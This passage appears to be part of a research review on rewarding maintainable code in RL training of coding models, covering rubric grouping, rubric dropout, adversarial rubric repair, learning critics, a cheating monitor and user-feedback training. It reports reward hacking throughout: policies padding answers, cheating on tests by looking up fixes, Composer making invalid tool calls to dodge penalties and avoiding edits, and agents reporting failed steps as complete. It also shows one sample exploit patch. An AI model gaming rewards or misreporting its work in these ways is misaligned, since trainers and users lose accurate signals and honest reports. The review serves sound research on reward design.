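| Copies the rates and meets none of the four | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Copies the rates but meets the other three | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Calls `shipping_cost` and names the multiplier, but has no docstring or annotations | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Meets all four | 1 | 1 |

The sum scores well-documented duplicate code higher than a function that reuses the existing rates. Grouping removes that advantage, but it scores the two functions equally, so comparing them provides no training signal for GRPO.

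Let $q_i$ be 1 if a patch meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $W_k$ be the total weight of the criteria in group $k$. The grouped reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds. Suppose the policy calls `shipping_cost` in 10 per cent of rollouts and meets each of the other three criteria in 90 per cent, independently. With the sum, meeting any one criterion in another 1 per cent of rollouts adds the same expected reward. With the product, that improvement adds nine times as much for `shipping_cost` as for docstrings, because the function still copies the rates in most rollouts, and a docstring then earns nothing.

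*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this idea, under the name ProRubric, on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness, the score on separate doctor-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets of criteria.

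| Reward during training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups, with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| All criteria in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

A failure clause names a flaw that cancels a group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. For the parcel code, the flaw might be a second copy of any delivery rate.

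The policy trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Cutting answer length by 42 per cent raised appropriateness only to 27.1. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline on what rubrics leave out, but here, regrouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss.

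The improvement may not have come from requiring every criterion to hold. A version with partial credit for each group of criteria reached 36.3, and one overall score did as well as the grouped criteria. In all of these rewards, no single criterion earns points by itself. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from one overall score. But when all the criteria were put in one group, about two-thirds of GRPO groups received identical rewards and gave the policy no learning signal.

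All the trained policies in the table remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward, and the ProRubric policy's answers were about three times as long as the original model's. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of an 11-point loss, while also rewriting them recovered 7.5. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points with the weighted sum, so the results for code could differ too. Grouping would help little if a rubric's critical criteria were as easy to meet as the rest.

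### Hiding some of the criteria

A policy can earn the same easy credit at every training step if the rubric never changes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random share of the criteria at each step. It scores all rollouts on a task against the same remaining criteria, since GRPO would otherwise compare scores from different rubrics. The judge still scores the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

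Suppose four passing rollouts are equally good, except that one has a docstring that only repeats the function's name, and one criterion rewards that docstring. With the full rubric, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73. If the trainer drops a random half of the criteria, the rollout gets +1.73 about half the time and 0 otherwise. A rollout that is better on many criteria usually still scores higher whichever criteria remain. Dropout should slow the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement, but the tricks still get a positive advantage on average.

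Yang and colleagues trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benchmarks not used in training. The table gives Sonnet's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
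| 1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The largest model's 7-point gain in science is the clearest result, though its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The medical gains are much less certain. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but when they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped, it scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria made the largest model slightly worse in medicine, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

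Near-duplicate criteria make randomly dropping criteria less effective. If three criteria all reward comments, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Neither version helps much if the judge is biased on every criterion. If the comment "correct code" makes a judge more lenient on all of them, it will still raise the scores on those that remain.

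### Attacking a rubric before training

Dropout leaves the faults in a rubric where they are. RubricArmor, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tries to find and repair them before the policy can use them. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but does the task badly. For the criterion "calls `shipping_cost`", it might submit this:

```python
def express_cost(region, kilos):
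    shipping_cost(region, kilos)
    return (kilos * RATES[region] + 3) * EXPRESS_MULTIPLIER
```

The function calls `shipping_cost`, ignores the result and calculates the price from a second table of rates. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks. A separate model that does not see the rubric then checks that the fault is real and serious. A repair model might change the criterion to "calculates the express price from the value that `shipping_cost` returns". The system accepts the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds, but stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

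The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1 per cent with rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 77.1 per cent with RubricArmor's rubrics. The gains on the two sets about code were smaller, from 69.2 to 72.6 per cent and from 69.0 to 71.7 per cent. Asking a model to describe possible faults, instead of writing out a complete bad answer, raised the average only to 71.7 per cent.

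Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 general chat requests. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini graded the training answers and the closely related GPT-4.1 graded the results, so part of the gain could reflect preferences both models share. The researchers describe their evidence for less reward hacking as indirect. It includes better results when the benchmarks corrected for answer length.

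Repairing each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, though a trainer does this only once. The protection is also limited by which exploits the attacker finds. Seven attempts can reveal obvious gaps, but a training run may produce thousands of attempts on similar tasks. Repairing the rubric also doesn't fix a judge that misreads a sound criterion.

### A critic that names one fault

A critic that learns alongside the policy can look for faults as they appear. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train such a critic to name one place where each answer probably fails. For code, the critic proposes a test, which an external validator then checks. If the code fails a valid test, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If the code survives, the rewards are reversed.

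One check can be enough because an answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, and that depends on its worst result:

$$\text{correct}(a) = \min_{c}\, R(a, c)$$

Here $R(a,c)$ is 1 if answer $a$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it does not. Unlike a perfect critic, a real one sometimes misses a requirement that the answer fails, and the policy is then rewarded for a flawed answer.

Wu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding models and compared their average scores on standard programming benchmarks:

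| Source of the reward | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Fixed tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| Critic that learns | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC's critic outperforms fixed tests by less than one point, but it used 2,000 problems and about 192,000 test runs, compared with 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs for the fixed tests.

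Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether its training mattered. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent, and its tests became minor variations on earlier ones. The share stayed above 39 per cent for the critic that kept learning. The policy finally scored 93.3 per cent on the HumanEval benchmark with the learning critic and 92.1 per cent with the frozen one, a difference of about two of the benchmark's 164 problems. The fall in useful tests is better evidence that the policy was adapting to the frozen critic.

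In an experiment on short biographies, the policy adapted to a frozen critic by making fewer statements, which gave the critic fewer chances to catch an error. A slightly higher proportion of its statements were true than with a learning critic, but each biography contained about 18 correct facts, compared with 22. When the researchers replaced the validator's answers with random ones, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

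RLAC is hard to use for maintainability because it needs a reliable validator. A script can check a critic's claim that a patch contains a second copy of the island rate. But only a person or another judge can decide whether the critic is right that `discount` is a misleading name, and the policy could learn to exploit that judge instead.

### Choosing what a judge sees

A judge can also make mistakes because it has too much to read or the wrong information. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, reward models for finding the few facts that settle a decision. In their basic design, one model proposes a set of tests and a second may add more. A judge compares two programs using the test results. The first model's reward is

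$$r_1 = 2S_1 - S_2 - 4D$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ measure how short each model's set of tests is, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is 1 if the added tests change the judge's decision. The second model gets the opposite reward, $-r_1$.

Suppose the limit is ten tests and the first model proposes three, so that $S_1 = 0.7$. If the second model adds nothing, the first model's reward is 0.7, compared with 0.4 if it had proposed six tests. But if the second model adds one test to the original three and the judge changes its verdict, the first model's reward is 1.4 − 0.6 − 4, or −3.2. The reward therefore favors leaving out irrelevant tests, and much more strongly favors including any test that could change the verdict.

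In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests for Claude Sonnet 5, which could not see the code. A simple request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity cut the average to just under two but made the judge less accurate. Describing the reward scheme in the prompt produced fewer tests and better decisions than the ordinary prompts did.

Hudson and colleagues then trained eight open models with a version of the reward. The number of tests in the evidence fell for six of them, but the judge's accuracy at choosing the correct program stayed about the same for most. The researchers did not train a code-writing policy on the judge's decisions, so the experiment does not show whether such a judge is harder to exploit.

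A similar scheme could direct a maintainability judge to the few lines of a large patch that matter. However, a model that explains why code is hard to maintain could mislead the judge, whereas a model that selects tests cannot change their results. The scheme rewards changing the judge's assessment, which is useful only if the changes tend to make the assessment more accurate.

### Checking progress with another judge

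A trainer can leave the reward unchanged and use a better judge to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues did this in the dropout experiments by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy every 20 steps. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Even if Claude is a stricter grader, constant strictness would lower all its scores and would not explain why they fell after the peak.

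Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for every reward. Choosing a judge from another model family also helps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge detected a smaller loss of appropriateness than DeepSeek did. But a different family is no guarantee, since the policy that invented rules fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

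Mahmoud and colleagues call their stopping signal the self-internalization gap, and it needs no second judge. For answers that the policy writes with the rubric in its prompt, it compares their probability with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ is −0.50 and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ is −0.62, the gap is −0.12. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the gap from ten answers to each of 300 prompts.

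With a weak training judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, around when the stronger panel's scores peaked, and in some runs it widened again. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

However, the gap can only show whether the policy is still learning to follow the rubric, which may be faulty. With the strong training judge, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, yet the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers on most prompts. If a code rubric gives too much credit for comments, the gap would keep closing as the policy learned to write too many. A trainer would still need someone to review the code without using the rubric.

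### The Qwen team's monitor

The largest improvement reported for any of these methods comes from the Qwen team's monitor in *The Verification Horizon*, which penalises rollouts suspected of cheating on tests. It searches each rollout's commands, network access and edited files for known patterns, such as opening the original pull request or looking for the commit that contains the fix.

The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and turned off the network for tasks that did not need it. The policy still found other exploits, so after each stretch of training an agent reviewed a sample of recent rollouts, especially those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If a new trick recurred, the team added it to the list of patterns before training continued.

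Successful cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent of attempts on average across three benchmarks, and from 41.35 to 0.70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified alone. The paper's introduction credits the average fall to the monitor together with a "quality judge", but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor. Despite its name, the quality judge filters out faulty training tasks and never assesses the code that the policy writes.

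The monitor counted the same cheating that it penalised, and its job was easier than judging code quality would be. Looking up the official fix leaves a trace in the command log and breaks a clear rule. Padding a function with comments leaves no such trace, and whether a comment is padding depends on who will read it. A monitor could still catch some cruder tricks, such as comments that praise the code or address the grader.

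### Updating the judge during training

The Qwen team concludes from its work that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so verifiers have to improve alongside it. The team argues that any verifier captures only part of what the user wants, and a stronger policy gets better at finding what the verifier misses.

RLAC gives direct evidence for updating the judge during training. Its frozen critic found fewer real errors as the policy adapted, while the updated critic held up better. The Rubric Dropout runs also support updating, since quality fell under a fixed rubric and a weak judge. The monitor's results are weaker support because they compare having a monitor with having none, which cannot show how much of the benefit came from updating it.

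There is also evidence that a good fixed judge can stay useful for a long time. The strong training judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used was still giving a useful signal when training ended. They trained one small policy for a limited run, and a stronger policy might eventually have learned to exploit the judge. But a trainer with a fixed budget only needs the judge to last until the budget runs out. There is good evidence that weak fixed judges lose their value during training, but these experiments don't show that every fixed reward must fail.

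Updating the judge can change what a score of 0.8 means, so the trainer needs a fixed measure to tell whether the policy is improving. An update also requires reliable information about what the old judge got wrong. RLAC gets this by checking proposed tests, and the Qwen team gets it from command logs. For a readability judge, the closest equivalent is to have developers compare samples of the policy's latest code, which is slow and expensive, and they will not always agree.

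## Rewarding code by what happens to it later

A maintainability judge predicts how hard a piece of code will be to change. A trainer could instead have an agent change the code and base the reward on how well that goes. This method doesn't depend on an opinion about style, and a comment praising the code raises the reward only if it helps the agent make the change.

### A reward from follow-up tasks

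Such a reward might work like this:

1. The policy solves a task, and the usual tests check its code.
2. Another agent, whose weights stay fixed, gets a copy of that code and a request to extend it. It has no record of how the policy wrote the code.
3. Tests check the extension and confirm that the original features still work.
4. The trainer repeats steps 2 and 3 with other requests, several times each.

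With $K$ requests and $M$ attempts at each, the reward could be

$$R = c\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_{km}\right)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the policy's own code passes its tests and 0 otherwise, $z_{km}$ is 1 if attempt $m$ at request $k$ passes and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the follow-up requests count. Every rollout in a GRPO group gets the same requests, so a hard request lowers all their scores and the comparison stays fair.

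For the parcel function, the requests might be to raise the handling fee and to add a sixth region. A current agent would almost certainly manage both on either version of the function, so every rollout would get full marks and the policy would learn nothing. Requests have to be hard enough for messy code to cause some failures, and hard requests take time. On the benchmark described in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each request after the first. At that pace, a group of eight rollouts, with three requests and four attempts at each, needs 96 extra agent runs, or about 72 hours of agent time. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute.

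The result would also be noisy. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found that agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier code instead of the developers'. Suppose two of the policy's solutions differ by that much and follow-ups succeed about half the time. With 12 runs on each solution, the standard error of the difference is

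$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{12}} \approx 0.20$$

or 20 points, several times the real difference. About 640 runs on each solution would bring it down to 2.8 points. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but the trainer would still be buying a weak signal at a high price.

Assigning credit is also difficult. If the requests form a chain, a failure at the third may come from the policy's original design, from the other agent's second change, or from bad luck. Starting every request from the policy's own code avoids this, but then problems that build up over several changes never appear. In either case, GRPO gives one advantage to the whole rollout, so a well-chosen function name and a bad division between files receive the same advantage.

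A policy could exploit this reward by guessing future requests and implementing them in advance, which would fill the code with features nobody asked for. Pan and colleagues checked for this in agents that had no such incentive, and found the next task already solved in only 10 of 647 cases. Training might raise that number quickly if the requests were predictable.

### SlopCodeBench

Researchers have mostly used the idea for benchmarks. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents build 36 programs over 196 stages. An agent starts with an empty folder. At each later stage it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and build on it in later stages.

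One program searches source code, at first only in Python files, then in JavaScript and C++ as well. Later stages add searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version later has to rewrite much of it.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. *Erosion* is the concentration of complexity in a few overgrown functions. Each function $f$ has a mass

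$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of branches plus one) and SLOC is the number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other code.

The parcel function with five branches has a CC of 6 and 16 lines, so its mass is 24, none of which counts as eroded. With ten regions, the CC rises to 11 and the mass to about 61, all of which counts as eroded. The version with a table of rates keeps a CC of 1 however many regions the shop serves.

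Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop, in which seven options each had their own copy of the same two branches.

The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is uneven because many of the patterns on the list came from agent-written code, which tunes the measure to agents' habits rather than people's. The agents were also building programs from scratch, while many of the projects were mature.

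Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard had newer results in November 2026. A stage counts as solved if the code passes all the tests for that stage, including those from earlier stages.

| Model and effort setting | Stages solved, % | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3 | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
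| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3 | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

GPT-6 Sol came second and had the highest erosion of all 34 entries. Opus 5.5 wrote much tidier code at the higher effort setting but solved slightly fewer stages. If erosion and verbosity made code harder for agents to extend, tidier entries should do better, but there is little sign of that here.

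In a prompting experiment that points the same way, Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid a list of bad habits. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. The share stayed the same for another model and fell slightly for a third. The instructions might have distracted the models from getting the program right, which would hide any benefit from the tidier code. For most of the models, the code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage.

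### Multi-step SWE

Multi-step SWE, from November 2026, uses much larger requests. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, with two to four hours allowed per step. One task is to write an interpreter in Java for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrade it through successive versions to 5.5.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8 per cent of steps but completing only 18.5 per cent of its attempts at whole tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 6.9 per cent. Thirty-eight of the tasks were never completed by any model.

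Successes and failures cluster across all nine models, with a step passing 70.2 per cent of the time after a success and 14.1 per cent of the time after a failure. Opus 5.5 therefore completes an eight-step task much more often than the 1 per cent or so that would be expected if its steps succeeded or failed independently.

That gap has at least three possible explanations. Bad code from earlier steps may make later steps harder. Some tasks are also harder than others at every step. And most of the graders retest earlier features, so a bug left over from step 2 can by itself make step 3 fail. Zeng and colleagues plan to run each step from a correct reference solution as well, which would separate these causes. The clustering also means that eight steps in a chain give a trainer much less information than eight separate tests.

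### Agents on agent-written code

Two studies make that kind of comparison by giving agents the same task on different starting code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a system called CodeThread from existing benchmarks. They emptied the functions that a benchmark task would later change and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour without already solving the later task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once on the human-written code and once on the agent-written code.

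Of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, 12 did worse on the agent-written code than on the human-written code, three did better and one did the same. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. Each combination was run only once, and the smallest comparison had only 16 tasks, so individual results are unreliable. The projects are public, so the models may also have seen the human versions in training, which would make that code easier for them to work with regardless of its quality.

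Patel and colleagues then looked at 405 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, to see what predicted which one did. The complexity and length of the agent's first piece of code did not predict this, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship. But a change in how the code handled bad input or errors multiplied the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed by 1.83.

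The parcel functions differ in this way, because only the version with the table stops with an error for an unknown region. Suppose an agent is later asked to show "We don't deliver there" whenever the lookup fails. Code that catches the error works with the table version but never runs with the branching version, which raises no error. The agent could adapt, but only if it notices this.

These differences explain only part of the gap. When Patel and colleagues asked a judge model to trace failures back to these differences, it found a direct link in about a fifth of cases.

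SWE-Maintain, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed every old and new test, and the difference between the two starting points on the new task's tests alone.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on new task alone, points |
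|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 | −5.6 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 | −1.4 |

Two-thirds of the time, the agent started from code that was already broken, and it almost never repaired the fault. In 28 per cent of those cases, the code was missing work because the agent had failed to produce any valid change for the previous task. When its earlier code passed, the agent did about as well starting from that code as from the developers' code.

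Pan and colleagues conclude that the main debt coding agents leave to later agents is failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain. Their data support this for short sequences of small changes. The typical project had fewer than 2,000 lines and the typical developer's patch changed 17 lines, so a poor design had little chance to cause trouble. The result for passing code is also less precise on the new task alone, with a 95 per cent interval of −4.0 to +1.1 points, which does not rule out a modest negative effect.

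None of the six properties tested in the agent's earlier changes, including size and complexity, predicted when those changes would hurt the next task. Simpler code was associated with more cases where only the attempt on the agent's code succeeded. The clearest pattern was that earlier changes helped when they had already touched the functions the next task needed, but nobody can know in advance which functions those will be.

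CodeThread found that agents' code caused trouble later even when it passed its tests, while SWE-Maintain found no such effect. The studies used different models and projects, but in both, behaviour mattered more than style. Much of the trouble CodeThread detected came from behaviour that the existing tests did not check. A trainer could catch some of it with more thorough tests, using a small fraction of the resources a follow-up reward needs.

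### Tidy code and token use

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) varied code cleanliness by having agents make a second version of each of six codebases, either messing up a clean one or cleaning a messy one while its tests kept passing. They measured cleanliness with SonarQube, a static analyser sold by the company they both work for. Their main finding is more credible because it isn't the one their employer would have wanted.

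Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version of the code, 660 runs in all. It passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 per cent on the messier code. Because both scores were so close to the maximum, the experiment could have missed a benefit that appears only on harder tasks.

The cleaner code did take less work. The agent read 7.1 per cent fewer tokens, wrote 8.5 per cent fewer, and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited. The reduction in tokens read came mainly from tasks that involved several modules, where it was 10.7 per cent. There was no reduction for tasks inside one very complex piece of code, perhaps because cleaning had spread the same logic over more functions, which the agent had to find.

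In the best case, cleaning split two functions of several hundred lines into about ten named helpers each. The agent could then search for the helper it needed, and it read 35 per cent fewer tokens. But the results varied a lot. Of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference, the agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 and more in 11, a split that chance could easily produce.

A reward that counted tokens on follow-up tasks instead of passes would still be noisy. Among ten identical runs, the one that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. If the logarithms of the counts are roughly normal, a trainer would need about 130 runs on each of two solutions for a 7 per cent difference to be twice its standard error. That is fewer than 640, but still far too many for every rollout.

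### Whether anyone needs to read the code

If agents will do all the later maintenance, these results only weakly support rewarding readability. Tidy code may save agents some tokens, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps them succeed. In that case, a trainer would do better to spend the money on tests for error handling and earlier features.

Readable code then matters mostly because people have to maintain it and check the agents' work. The maintainers in METR's study, who would have been responsible for the code afterwards, turned down working patches because of their quality. In Multi-step SWE, agents reported 52 per cent of the steps they failed as complete, without mentioning any problem. A developer who can't follow the code has to trust such a report or rely on tests that may have the same gaps as the agent's own.

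A developer who asks another model to explain the code might never need to read it, provided the explanation is good. But the developer has no easy way to check the explanation without reading the code.

None of these experiments had people do the follow-up work. Patel and colleagues left it out because it would have required recruiting many developers. The *Echoes of AI* experiment did use people, but its estimate was too uncertain to settle much. So nobody knows whether code that is easy for agents to extend is also easy for people to extend. Training could improve one without the other. An agent can search a large codebase in seconds and easily open thirty files, so rewarding a policy for the agent's success might not teach it to keep related code together. A trainer who wants code that people can read therefore has to reward readability directly, through a judge or through people's own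 reactions.

### Signals from users

Companies that run coding tools can see some of those reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, which Cursor uses to train its own coding model, Composer. The company releases a version to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs its usual benchmarks to catch regressions, and releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens.

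In a live comparison, the trained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These changes are small, and they were reported by Cursor, which sells the product. Cursor does not publish the full reward, so it isn't clear whether the model was rewarded for edits that stayed in the codebase or whether this was only used to check the result. The company calls the training signal noisy and says it needs large batches to make progress.

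Composer also exploited this reward. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call (a badly formed request to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

In another exploit, more relevant to code quality, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost no points for code it didn't write. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer did it, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the formula. A reward for maintainable code could also lead a model to put off edits, since the large redesign that a project needs is also the edit most likely to go wrong.

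Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. That is probably true of code that doesn't work, but it is less true of maintainability, because users usually respond within an hour and a misleading name may not cause problems for months. Rewarding code for surviving can even favor bad code, because people may leave a tangled function alone when they are afraid to touch it.

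The Qwen team also trains on feedback from users, drawing signals from both their messages and their behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers because they know what they wanted. The team reports gains on five internal benchmarks, including one of 13.3 percentage points. Outsiders can't examine those benchmarks, and the team does not present the 13.3-point gain as an improvement in maintainability.

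### A critic trained on what survives

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, trains a small model called a critic to read the record of an agent's work and predict its later outcomes (*Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code*, 2026). One of these outcomes is *code survival*, the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the final merged change. If an agent writes 100 lines and 60 of them are in the merged version, survival is 0.6.

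The critic produces a prediction in about a second, which avoids the delay, but labels for training it are scarce. OpenHands could match only about 4 per cent of its records to a survival figure and 6 per cent to a merge decision, so it also trained the critic to predict 24 features that a reader can identify from any record, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request or did more than the user asked for.

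*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) found that critics trained only on benchmark results predicted real outcomes slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48. Training on merge decisions raised the AUC to 0.58, and training on code survival raised it to 0.69. The last two figures are not directly comparable because each critic had to predict the outcome it was trained on, and survival may be easier to predict than a merge. The paper suggests one reason is that a merge can depend on things like whether a reviewer was available.

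Even at 0.69, the critic makes many ranking mistakes, but it still helped choose among finished attempts. On SWE-bench tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, using the critic to pick the best of eight gave a success rate of 73.8 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for a random pick. The SWE-RM experiments showed that a critic that is useful for selection isn't necessarily safe as a training reward. OpenHands reports using its critic to select attempts and to stop early, but not to train a policy.

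Code survival is measured only up to the merge, so it mostly reflects what a reviewer or user changed right away. A company with years of records could train a similar critic on later events, such as how often developers had to rewrite a function, but by the time those labels were available, they would apply to code written by much older models.

### How these signals compare with a judge

| Signal | What it responds to | Delay | How a policy could exploit it |
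|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a rubric | How the code reads to a model | Seconds to minutes | Comments, length and wording that the judge favours |
| Follow-up tasks | Whether an agent can extend the code | Minutes to hours | Building likely requests in advance |
| Users' reactions | Whether the user kept the edit and seemed satisfied | Up to an hour at Cursor | Avoiding risky edits |
| Critic trained on survival | Whether the work resembles code that people kept | About a second | The same weaknesses as other reward models |

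Follow-up tasks are the hardest of these signals to game with padding, since extra comments don't make a test pass. But they measure how easily an agent can work with the code, which so far has depended more on whether the code behaves correctly than on whether it is tidy. Users' reactions are better evidence of what people want, though mostly in the first hour. A judge is the only signal that can assess a misleading name as soon as the policy writes it, but it is also the easiest to fool.

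Follow-up tasks are much more practical for checking a policy than for rewarding each rollout. Hundreds of runs are too many for scoring one solution, but they are practical for comparing two versions of a model, because they can be spread over hundreds of different solutions. Pan and colleagues' 1,996 pairs were enough to measure a 5.6-point difference to within about 1.6 points. A trainer could compare the policy before and after training on a judge's scores in the same way, and have developers attempt a small sample of the follow-ups as well.
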